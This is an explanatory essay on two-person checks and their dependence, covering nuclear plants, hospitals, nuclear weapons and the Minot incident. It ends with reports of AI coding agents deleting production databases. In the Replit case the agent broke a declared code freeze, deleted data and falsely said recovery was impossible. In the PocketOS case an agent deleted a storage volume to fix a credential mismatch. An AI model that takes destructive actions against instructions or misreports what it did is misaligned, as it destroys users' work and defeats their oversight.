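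For such work, the Department of Energy accepts a side-by-side check, which its 1993 guide calls "concurrent dual verification". The 2009 handbook acknowledges that this check cannot be truly independent, since both people are at the component together. The 1993 guide partly addresses this by having the operator and the verifier identify the component independently before they agree on the action. The operator acts only after they agree, while the verifier watches.

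The order of these steps matters, as it does when a second pilot reads the engine display before agreeing to a shutdown. If the operator and verifier both look up the number and find the breaker before either speaks, they will usually disagree openly when one of them has misread a label. Having the verifier name the breaker first would probably help further, particularly when the operator is his boss.

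Two people who identify a component separately are still not fully independent. They read the same procedure, so a wrong number in it misleads both. They may also have had the same training and the same briefing that morning, and the verifier knows that a colleague is waiting. The method is therefore much better at catching slips in carrying out a step than mistakes in choosing it, because both people can find breaker 14 without either asking whether anyone should open it.

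Even this amount of checking is impractical for every component. The guide allows supervisors to exempt a component if a wrong position would not affect the system or if a reliable indication would reveal it immediately. A position light alone does not justify an exemption. Supervisors can also exempt a component if the verifier would receive a significant radiation dose, but they should check it another way, such as with a remote instrument.

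### The wrong pair of buttons at Davis-Besse

In a pressurised water reactor like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio, water heated by the core passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water. Pumps must keep refilling the generators after the reactor shuts down, because the core still gives off heat. Generators of this type can boil dry in as little as five minutes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes how the plant lost all feedwater on 9 June 1985. At 1:35 a.m. one of the two main pumps stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Two valves then closed unnecessarily and cut off the steam that drove the other main pump. The operators had to rely on two auxiliary pumps.

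A protection system started these pumps when the water in a steam generator was low. It also cut off the water to a generator whose steam pressure was low, because low pressure could mean that a steam pipe had burst. An operator could trigger either response by hand from a panel with five pairs of buttons.

The operator saw the water falling and asked the shift supervisor for permission to trigger the low-water response before the system triggered it automatically, and the supervisor agreed. The operator went to the panel and pressed the top pair of buttons, for low steam pressure, instead of the fourth pair, for low water. The system responded as it was designed to if two pipes had burst, and isolated both steam generators from the auxiliary pumps.

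The panel made this slip easy to make. It was knee-high and behind the main console, the pairs of buttons were identical, and their labels did not clearly describe their function. He had never triggered the system by hand before, and the simulator he trained on did not include it. The plant's owner had told the regulator in January that improving the buttons was among its main priorities, because an error could block the water supply, but it did not expect to finish the redesign until late 1986.

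The supervisor's permission did not prevent the error, because the supervisor approved a correct intention and nobody checked which buttons the operator had chosen. To an observer, the two would have seemed to agree on the action. In concurrent verification, a second person would have gone to the panel, found the low-water buttons independently and compared his choice with the operator's. This would probably have exposed the error, although the poor labels might have confused him too.

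It would also have taken very little time. One of the protection system's two channels had automatically detected low water four seconds before the operator pressed the buttons. The other detected it five seconds after, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985), but the low-pressure command took precedence. The operator therefore risked isolating both generators to gain about five seconds on one channel. He could not have known the exact figure, but he knew the system was about to act, which was a good reason to take his time or leave the buttons alone.

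The supervisor noticed that the valves were in the wrong positions and corrected the command about a minute after the error. But the two valves that had closed to isolate the generators did not reopen, either automatically or from the control room. If the equipment had worked, the error would have had no significant effect on safety.

The plant's owner later concluded that a switch in each valve's motor was set wrongly, so the motor stopped before it could open the valve against high pressure on one side. One of the valves had stuck shut in March 1984, and engineers had changed a different setting and returned it to service without reproducing the fault. The owner had also wrongly specified that the valves' only safety function was to close. On paper the isolation command could be reversed in a minute, but nobody had tested reversing it under that pressure. Similarly, a company that has never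 restored a database from its backups has not tested whether it can reverse a deletion.

Both auxiliary pumps had meanwhile stopped because their steam turbines ran too fast, and pressing the wrong buttons may have contributed. A low-pressure command aligns each pump with the opposite steam generator, and the turbines were drawing steam through long crossover pipes. The plant's owner believed that steam had condensed in these pipes and caused the excess speed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice. Operators ran to locked rooms deep in the plant and opened the two stuck valves by hand in about three and a half minutes. They restored water to the generators after roughly 12 minutes, and there was no major damage to the plant or abnormal release of radioactivity.

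The work on the auxiliary pumps shows why adding a second person may not help. Two operators, neither of whom had done the job before, each tried to open a valve that admitted steam to a pump. Both thought they had succeeded, but they had only taken up the slack in the handwheels. The assistant shift supervisor arrived and saw immediately that the valves were still closed. If the two operators had checked each other's work, each would probably have confirmed that the other's valve was open.

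### Putting a number on dependence

Swain and Guttmann (1980) developed THERP, the best-known method for estimating the effect of dependence, in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. An analyst chooses a level by judging how close two tasks are in time, place and function.

Let $N$ be the share of errors that the checker would miss if the performer had no influence on him. The formulas give the share he misses once the performer has made an error. The last two columns use an assumed value of 1 per cent for both $N$ and the share of jobs in which the performer errs.

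| Dependence | Checker's miss rate after an error | With $N = 0.01$ | Jobs in which both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | $(1 + 19N)/20$ | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | $(1 + 6N)/7$ | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | $(1 + N)/2$ | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | $1$ | 1 | 0.01 |

In 10,000 jobs, a performer working alone would make about 100 errors. An independent checker would miss about one of them, and a highly dependent checker would miss about 50. Multiplying the two error rates, as people often do when arguing for a second signature, is correct only if the checker is independent.

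Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

$$P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{performer errs}) = a + (1 - a)N,$$

where $a$ is the degree of dependence: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. An easy way to read this is that the checker repeats the performer's error in a share $a$ of cases, and checks as if he were alone in the rest.

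More training or urging will achieve almost nothing while $a$ stays at one half. If a highly dependent checker became so good that he would never miss an error on his own, $N$ would fall from 0.01 to zero, but his actual miss rate would fall only from 50.5 to 50 per cent. Reducing the dependence from high to low would cut the miss rate to about 6 per cent with no change in the checker's skill. A more capable AI reviewer likewise achieves almost nothing if it shares the errors of the model it checks.

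Adding more checkers is also inefficient. If each new checker is highly dependent on the one before, each lets through just over half of the remaining errors. On these assumptions, seven of them would do only as well as one independent checker, although seven signatures would look far more reassuring than one.

### What the formulas rest on

The general shape of these formulas is sensible, but the values of $a$ have no documented technical basis. Yang and Park point out that the THERP handbook recommended revising the values as data became available, but that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The joint failure rates above therefore illustrate how much dependence can matter, but they do not reliably predict how many errors a particular pair of people will make.

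Yang and Park tried to estimate $a$ from experiments in which students ran a simplified simulator of a nuclear plant. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. The analysis covered one scenario, in which the students raised the reactor's power from 2 to 50 per cent. For pairs of steps in the procedure, Yang and Park compared how often a student failed both steps with how often the student failed the earlier one.

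The example estimates range from about 20 to 100 per cent, but each is based on only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. For one pair of steps, a single joint failure in 12 trials gave an estimate of 25 per cent, and a second would have doubled it. The calculation also needs a value for $N$, which Yang and Park took from another method because they could not measure it.

A more basic limitation is that the same student performed both steps. Someone who misunderstands the plant at one step may well misunderstand it at the next, but that is weak evidence about whether a colleague would share the misunderstanding. The results suggest that dependence was lower when the two steps used different areas of the display. If that also holds between people, a checker should look up the target on a different screen, but the analysis is preliminary and a separate experiment would be needed to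 test this.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed a dependency model that accounts for how a first failure changes the context of later actions. This seems closer to what happened at Kegworth, where closing a throttle changed the instrument readings that the pilots would later have needed. The model gives analysts a better reason for choosing a level of dependence than whether two people were in the same room, though it still requires a lot of judgement.

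### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best measurements of how second-person checks work in practice, because nurses give thousands of doses and many hospitals require a second nurse to check them. Researchers distinguish primed checks from independent checks. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this is five milligrams for bed three, can you check it?" In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer.

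*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) is a study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded what each nurse gave and how a colleague checked it. A reviewer who did not know what checking had taken place then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

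The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out a primed check on 3,296 of these, or 92.5 per cent, and an independent check on only 36, or 1 per cent. The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. An auditor counting signatures would have seen nearly full compliance, since a second nurse was involved with almost every dose.

For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or some harm. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to determine how well independent checking works.

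If primed checks had THERP's high dependence, the second nurse would catch almost half of the first nurse's errors, and the odds ratio would be about 0.5 or lower. The lower end of the interval is 0.65, so either the dependence was closer to complete or many of the errors were ones the check did not cover, such as giving an injection too quickly. The study was also observational, and the few doses that missed their required check may have differed in other ways.

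The hospital did not require a double-check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to double-check 416 of them. The odds of an error in these 416 doses were 0.71 times the odds in doses without a double-check, a statistically significant difference. A second nurse may check more attentively when a colleague asks because something looks odd than when a form requires two signatures. But nurses who ask for optional checks may also be more careful in general, which could explain part of the difference.

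Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. This is a lot of nursing time for a procedure with no clear benefit, particularly since tired or hurried nurses may make more errors elsewhere.

The wider literature is inconclusive. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies. Ten were observational, two were randomised trials and one was a randomised trial in a simulated setting. Of the three studies they rated as good quality, one found that double-checking reduced errors, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished primed from independent checks. Most of this research therefore doesn't separate independent checks, which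 ought to work, from primed checks, which may have little effect.

A simulated trial by Douglass and colleagues (2018) had more encouraging results. The researchers planted two errors and compared nurses working alone with nurses working in pairs. All the pairs noticed that they had the wrong vial, against 54 per cent of the nurses working alone. Only 33 per cent of the pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, against 9 per cent of the nurses working alone. The trial was small, so these percentages are imprecise. But the difference between the two errors makes sense, because anybody can find a wrong vial by reading its label, while finding a wrong dose means redoing the calculation. Requiring the second person to work out their own answer should therefore help most with errors like the wrong dose.

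### Sagan's case against adding checkers

Primed checks may reduce safety as well as waste time. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which is mainly about guards at nuclear sites, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding people or devices as backups can make a system less safe.

Sagan gives three reasons why adding a backup, such as a second checker, may not make a system safer. The backup can itself cause a failure, including one that disables everything else, just as an extra guard hired to prevent theft may turn out to be a thief. People also make less effort when they think somebody else will do the work, so two checkers may each rely on the other. Finally, an organisation may respond to a backup by taking more risks, for example by speeding up production, and so lose the safety it gained.

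Davis-Besse had a mechanical backup that could have disabled the equipment it backed up. The plant had an electric startup pump in addition to its two auxiliary pumps, and operators could once start it from the control room with a single switch. Its pipes ran through the rooms that held both auxiliary pumps and were not built to the same earthquake standard, so a burst pipe might have disabled all three. In January 1985 the plant reduced this risk by closing four valves and removing the startup pump's fuses. When both auxiliary pumps failed five months later, the assistant shift supervisor had to go around the plant opening the valves and putting the fuses back. He did it in about four minutes, although other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes to walk through the procedure.

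The main reply to Sagan comes from researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where many people watch the same landing and listen to the same conversations, and a junior sailor can stop the operation. They considered this overlap an important reason such dangerous work so rarely went wrong. On their account, whether people relax when others are watching depends largely on whether the organisation expects them to speak up and rewards them for it.

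Sagan does not claim that redundancy always fails, so both sides can accept that the result depends on how people respond. The formulas make the disagreement more precise. Let $p$ be the performer's error rate without a checker, $p'$ the rate once he knows that somebody will check, $m$ the checker's miss rate and $q$ the rate of new failures that the checker introduces. Adding the checker improves safety only if

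$$p'm + q < p.$$

If a performer who errs in 1 per cent of jobs becomes twice as careless because he trusts the checker, his error rate rises to 2 per cent. Ignoring any new failures, a highly dependent checker who misses 50.5 per cent of those errors leaves a final rate of 0.02 × 0.505, or just over 1 per cent, which is slightly worse than having no checker. An independent checker who misses only 1 per cent leaves a rate of 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 per cent, which is one-fiftieth of the rate without a checker.

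Sagan's warning about people relaxing therefore applies most to the checks that organisations find easiest to introduce, in which a colleague stands nearby, hears the answer and signs. It applies much less when the second person has to find the target himself. The hospital results fit this view but cannot confirm it, because they do not show whether the nurses became less careful or what independent checks would have achieved.

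Consulting more people can also delay an urgent action. When both steam generators at Davis-Besse were boiling dry, the emergency procedure called for cooling the core directly by pumping water through it. This would have released reactor coolant into the containment building and led to a long clean-up. The operator suggested it to the shift supervisor twice. The operations superintendent told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it within a minute if he could not restore the normal supply. The supervisor waited because he expected the auxiliary pumps to start at any moment, and said later that he had not wanted to take such a drastic step prematurely. The procedure already required it, but the instruments did not clearly show that the generators were dry.

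The pumps did start, so the delay caused no harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that operators will naturally discuss every alternative before taking a step with such costly consequences, and that procedures should therefore specify exactly when to take it. If a plant sets the threshold in advance and gives its operators an instrument that shows when they have reached it, the second person can check a reading instead of reopening the decision.

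## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons guards against deliberate misuse as well as error. Either person might want to tamper with the weapon or fire it without orders, so each must be able to recognise and stop a deliberate, unauthorised act by the other. In a nuclear plant or a hospital, the second worker is there to catch honest errors, and the procedures are written for two people who both want the job done correctly.

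### What the rule requires

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official US handbook, calls the two-person rule the most important aspect of procedural security. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. They must understand the safety and security requirements and be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* adds that each must be in a position to detect them.

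The second person must be authorised, have the relevant technical knowledge and be in a position to see the work. Only people who have passed a screening programme can be authorised. The programme includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and it continues for as long as the person holds the job. The knowledge requirement rules out a trustworthy guard who could watch a technician sabotage a warhead without noticing. The position requirement rules out an expert whose view is blocked by a partition.

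The second person also has to respond. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires team members to take "immediate, positive steps" to stop a wrong procedure or unauthorised act, and then report it. A signature on a form meets at most the first of these conditions, and it usually comes too late to stop anything.

The Air Force marks out "no-lone zones" around weapons and critical components. A violation depends on whether someone had the opportunity to tamper, not on the number of people in the zone. A lone person who could have tampered with a weapon has violated the rule even if he touched nothing. But a member of a larger team may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of everyone's sight, as long as he cannot reach the weapon from there and the others know where he is.

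The Air Force also restricts who can pair up. Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, presumably because the Air Force does not yet know enough about either. People who control entry to a zone cannot team up with anyone inside it, because a technician could then work alone on a weapon while his official partner stood at the gate.

Having two qualified people on duty does not guarantee that both are checking. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that in 2013, missile officers at two bases deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one of the two crew members slept. The Air Force lets one officer nap on duty, but only with the door closed. This exception is reasonable because the officer who stays awake cannot launch anything alone.

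### Launching a Minuteman

The equipment in a launch centre for the Minuteman, the US land-based nuclear missile, enforces the rule whether or not the officers are watching each other. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a launch centre in South Dakota that is now a museum.

An alarm would have alerted the two officers to a coded message, which they had to authenticate. They would then have unlocked a small red safe, taken one launch key each and strapped into their chairs. The commander would have read out the codes one character at a time, and the deputy would have verified and repeated each. At the end of the countdown, both would have turned their keys at the same time. The two switches were 12 feet apart, so an officer who had stolen his partner's key still could not have turned both at once.

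Clear covers also protected the key positions, according to the National Park Service. The covers guarded against accidental knocks, the callout could catch a misread character, and the distance between the key positions stopped one officer from acting alone.

In newer launch centres the officers sit side by side, so distance no longer prevents one person from reaching both officers' controls. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the missile wing in Wyoming, that a crew must turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, which one person cannot do with two hands.

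These safeguards would not stop two officers who had agreed to launch, or one who forced the other at gunpoint. The Air Force therefore counts a completed key turn as one "launch vote" and requires two votes from separate crews for a launch. The second vote can come from another launch centre or, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* notes, from an airborne command post.

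The designers also had to worry about a crew refusing a genuine order. The "always/never" rule, as people who work with nuclear weapons call it, requires that a weapon always work when the President orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Wiese reports that several launch centres together can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

Counting votes is a good way to balance the two aims. Suppose there are $n$ crews, each of which has a probability $u$ of casting an unauthorised vote over some period and a probability $f$ of failing to vote when a genuine order arrives. If a launch needs two votes and the crews act independently, then

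$$P(\text{unauthorised launch}) \approx \frac{n(n-1)}{2}u^2,$$

$$P(\text{genuine order fails}) = f^n + n(1-f)f^{n-1}.$$

The following figures are invented. They assume five crews, with $u$ at one in 10,000 and $f$ at one in ten.

| Votes needed | Unauthorised launch | Genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2,200 |
| All five | 1 in 10²⁰ | 41 per cent |

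Requiring two votes instead of one makes an unauthorised launch 5,000 times less likely, while a genuine order still almost always succeeds. Requiring all five would let any single crew block a launch. The calculation applies only when crews go wrong independently, but all five receive the same order, so a forgery that fooled one crew would probably fool the others.

### Locks that withhold the weapon

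The two-person rule protects a weapon only while two suitable people are with it. In the early 1960s, American weapons in Europe sat on allied aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, quotes a report to President Kennedy by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, on an inspection of one such aircraft in Germany. The only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly started to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

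Kennedy ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American nuclear weapons then with NATO commands. This led to the permissive action link, a device in or attached to a weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it until someone enters the right code. The people holding the weapon receive the code only when the President authorises the weapon's use. The device is an interlock, in the sense used earlier for cockpit controls, that releases only when permission has been given.

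The two-person rule alone relies on at least one of the two officers guarding a bomb being unwilling to misuse it. A code lock can stop them even if both are willing, because they cannot use the bomb without the code. The lock is also useful where there is no room for a second person, as in a single-seat aircraft. The Air Force bans interim-certified pilots from flying these aircraft with nuclear weapons, which implies that fully certified pilots may do so.

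Some weapons have no such lock of their own. Crews of US land-based missiles, missile submarines and strategic bombers need a code sent from outside before they can use their weapons, but this control is part of the launching system, not the weapon.

Someone with enough time can get past a coded lock, and the Department of Defense does not claim otherwise. It says the codes "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and it defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event. Some weapons therefore also have systems that detect tampering and disable critical parts, so a thief who gets past the lock may still be unable to use the weapon.

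The codes were hard to design. A technician who opened a lock to replace its power supply might learn its code, so the weapons could not all share one code. Giving each small batch its own code limited the damage from a leak, but the President then needed one command that could release many batches, and a technician who knew one batch's code could not be allowed to work out that command from it. Longer codes are harder to guess, but the weapons laboratories found that people could not use more than twelve digits under battlefield conditions.

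From the late 1970s, planners also worried that a Soviet strike might kill everyone authorized to release the codes, leaving the weapons intact but unusable. Giving one general a spare code would have solved this, but it would have meant trusting him completely. In 1979, cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a better method, called secret sharing.

A simple version hides the code in a straight line. Let $C$ be the code and choose a random slope $a$. Officer number $x$ receives the share

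$$s_x = C + ax.$$

If the code is 40 and the slope is 7, officer one receives 47 and officer two receives 54. Together they can work out that the slope is 7 and the code is 47 minus 7. Any two officers can do this because two points determine a line, but one officer can't tell which of the infinitely many lines through his point is the right one. Practical versions do the arithmetic so that a single share reveals nothing about the code. The scheme enforces a two-person requirement without a lock on a safe or 12 feet of separation, although it can't stop one officer from taking the other's share by force.

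A US warhead can detonate only if three conditions are met, which *Nuclear Command and Control* calls authorisation, environment and intent. Authorisation requires a valid code. Environment requires the weapon to detect something specific to its use, such as the weightlessness of a missile in flight. Intent requires an unmistakable signal from the officer in command. In modern weapons, according to the Department of Defense, a human must enter this signal, and the weapon cannot store it.

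The environmental condition is valuable because nobody can satisfy it by entering a code. Even an officer who has a genuine code and intends to use it should be unable to detonate a missile warhead on a workshop floor. The exception was the atomic demolition charge, which soldiers carried to its target and set off with a timer. That journey involved nothing distinctive enough for a sensor to detect, so the designers had to rely on a special container instead.

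### An authentic order can still be a bad one

All these devices protect the path from the President's decision to the weapon. They do not examine the decision.

| Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|
| Is an enemy attack really under way? | Warning sensors and the people who interpret them |
| Is a nuclear launch the right response? | The President |
| Did this order come from the President? | Each launch crew, by checking codes |
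| Does more than one person carry it out? | The switches and the second crew's vote |

The two officers in a launch centre can answer only the third question and help to satisfy the fourth. They have no satellite data, and the order comes without reasons. If the warning were false and the President believed it, the message would still be authentic and every later check would succeed. At Kegworth, two pilots also agreed to shut down an engine without both checking the diagnosis, but they had the instruments in front of them.

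The Air Force does not want crews to judge the decision to launch either. Wiese says the Air Force's screening programme removes people who are more likely to launch without an order or less likely to turn their keys when ordered. A second officer chosen partly for willingness to comply is a good check on a colleague who tries to launch without an order, but would rarely stop a launch that a president ordered rashly.

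In the United States, only the President can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Advisers may be on the call, but the President does not need anyone's agreement.

The best argument for giving the President sole authority to order a launch is that there may be little time to decide. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to reach the other side of the world, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. In that time, sensors have to detect the attack, officers have to interpret it, and crews need up to five minutes to launch. If the President also had to find a second official, who might be asleep or dead, the decision could come too late. An enemy who expected such a delay might be more tempted to attack. Sole authority also keeps the choice with an elected civilian and makes it clear to the armed forces whose order to follow.

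The argument against letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is that a president, though elected, can be deceived, ill or reckless. Every other part of the system is designed to guard against such failures by individuals. A screened technician may not be alone with even one warhead, so it is odd that one person can order the use of hundreds.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, he needed the agreement of the other two senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Unlike a Minuteman crew, which checks whether a launch order is authentic, Arkhipov was free to dispute the captain's belief that they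 were at war. One case cannot show how often a second officer would refuse, and the same power of refusal could block a justified launch.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the President is responding to an attack or starting one. The argument that a second person's consent would take too long is strong when missiles are already in the air, although less so for a country with submarines designed to retaliate after its land forces are destroyed. It is weak for a first strike that a president has been considering for days. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed a law that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised one. Opponents reply that allies rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional war goes badly, and that requiring a vote in Congress would make the threat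 less credible. That is a real drawback, but getting one other official's consent would be much quicker than a vote and would still prevent a president from ordering a first strike alone.

Official policy on automation addresses a different risk, that a machine might make the decision to launch. The US defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year contains the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command and control, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, says it permits AI in early warning and strategic communications but reserves the final authorisation of nuclear use for humans. This rules out a launch by a computer alone, but does less to stop a president with ten minutes to decide from ordering one because of an AI system's mistaken warning.

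### Six warheads at Minot

In August 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for about 36 hours, although dozens of people had the training or the duty to notice them.

Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota was sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot replaced the nuclear warheads with harmless payloads and hung the missiles under the wings of a B-52 bomber on two racks called pylons, each holding six missiles. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff replaced one of the pylons scheduled for 30 August with another whose parts were closer to expiry. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews used for daily work, so the crews fetched the original pylon. Nobody had prepared it, and its six missiles still had their nuclear warheads.

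Live and harmless missiles looked the same from outside, and Minot kept both in the same building. To tell them apart, somebody had to look through a small window in each missile. Crews had once marked pylons carrying harmless missiles by surrounding them with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 they used only a sheet of paper placed somewhere on the pylon.

Several people should still have found the warheads:

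| Person or team | Expected check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Storage crew | Establish the payload of every missile before any other work began | Did not do so properly |
| Towing crew | Check the payloads before moving the trailer | Hitched up the trailer while the first check was still going on, and made no check of their own |
| Scheduling office | Verify the pylon's status before letting it leave | Gave permission without verifying it |
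| Aircraft crew chief | Check the payloads before accepting them | Signed for them unchecked |
| Radar navigator | Inspect all 12 missiles | Looked at one, on the harmless pylon |

The B-52's pilots flew more than 1,400 miles without knowing what they were carrying. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's record of a hearing on the incident, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), a general acknowledged that the aircraft had none of the extra security that nuclear weapons require while it was at Minot. At Barksdale it stood unguarded for nine hours. Investigators told the committee that about 25 people had failed to perform a duty.

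*Nuclear Command and Control* uses the case to warn against multiplying the error rates of successive checkers. The checks at Minot were almost completely dependent on one another, because everyone began by believing these were harmless missiles on a routine transfer, and each person could assume, as Sagan would expect, that somebody earlier had looked.

Adding more people to each team would not have helped. The two-person rule applies to nuclear weapons, and the crews did not think they were handling any. Its protection depends on two things:

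$$P(\text{protected}) = P(\text{recognised}) \times P(\text{rule works} \mid \text{recognised}).$$

If crews mistook one live pylon in a thousand for a harmless one, perfect compliance with the two-person rule on the other 999 would not protect that one. Screening, no-lone zones and armed guards also apply only to pylons that crews recognize as live.

Investigators disagree about how much the official rules contributed. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, say that the crew chief had no duty to check each missile because the requirements were far less strict for a mission that everyone expected to be non-nuclear. He also had no training in nuclear weapons, although local procedure had him sign for the load. The Defense Science Board found nothing in the directives or checklists to suggest that the requirements differed by payload, but it did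 find crews who thought they could "verify" a payload without physically looking at it. On either account, people decided how carefully to check based on the same beliefs that the check was supposed to test.

Senator Carl Levin told the hearing that one person at Minot, a deputy maintenance chief, had noticed that the pylon's number did not match the one scheduled but had not reported it to his supervisor.

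At Barksdale, the crew that came to move the unloaded missiles into storage had the same reasons as everyone else to think they were harmless. They looked through the windows anyway, because their checklist required it, and found the warheads. This shows that an ordinary crew can catch the error without being suspicious, as long as they make the check before deciding what the object is.

A second case, caused by a wrong label, soon came to light. In 2005 a warehouse at Hill Air Force Base in Utah received a container of classified nose sections for Minuteman missiles. Spencer and colleagues report that staff did not open it to read the papers inside, and when the barcode later failed to scan, they chose a stock number that belonged to a helicopter battery. In 2006 the warehouse sent the parts to Taiwan, which had ordered batteries. Once the container was mislabeled, workers who followed the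 rules for batteries were handling it as its label required.

To start checks earlier, the Defense Science Board recommended that crews verify serial numbers and sign a formal document each time a nuclear-capable cruise missile changes hands outside the storage area, whatever payload they think it has. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles. If it covered every nuclear-capable missile, the checks would not depend on crews first recognizing that a missile carried a nuclear warhead. But crews would also have to check many missiles without nuclear warheads, and those at Minot had started to cut corners on a 45-minute inspection to save time.

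The board also recommended storing missiles with nuclear warheads in separate buildings from those without. The Air Force had prohibited storing them together until at least 1992, and Minot did so because it was short of space. Separate buildings cost money, but they are the more reliable protection because a crew that skips its inspection cannot mistakenly tow away a warhead from a building that has none.

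## Covers and interlocks for commands issued by AI agents

Minot kept live and harmless missiles in one building, so a crew that skipped an inspection could tow away a warhead. Until July 2025, Replit, whose AI agent builds web applications from plain-language requests, similarly used one database for previews, testing and live use, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. An agent experimenting with an unfinished application could therefore delete the records of the finished one.

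### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. He wanted a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and later found that the agent had deleted the database. It held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's company.

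The freeze consisted entirely of instructions to the agent, and nothing in Replit's system blocked changes while it was in force. Lemkin told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. When Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds, by his account in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

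The agent's reason for deleting anything is much less clear. Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after its queries came back empty. A language model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command. Lemkin also pressed the agent hard. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that he even had it write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. If the agent's explanation is roughly right, it treated an empty result as a fault to repair.

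It is also uncertain which command the agent ran. TechIssuesToday reports it as `npm run db:push`, but the better-known outlets left this detail out. Commands with names like this usually change a live database to match the structure described in the code. They are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits, according to Madden (2026) in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Madden leads engineering at Prisma, which makes a widely used database tool. If the agent did run this command, a safeguard that checked for the word "delete" would have missed it.

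Lemkin recovered the data using Replit's rollback feature. He still lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online. The agent had told him that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Replit's quick-start guide already said that a rollback covers database changes, according to The Stack, although SaaStr says the agent had no access to the company's documentation. The false answer was also dangerous, because an owner who believes it may not try to recover the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

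Besides Lemkin and the agent, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He called this unacceptable.

### PocketOS loses a volume in one call

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and customer records. Its founder, Crane, recounts in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, how an AI agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

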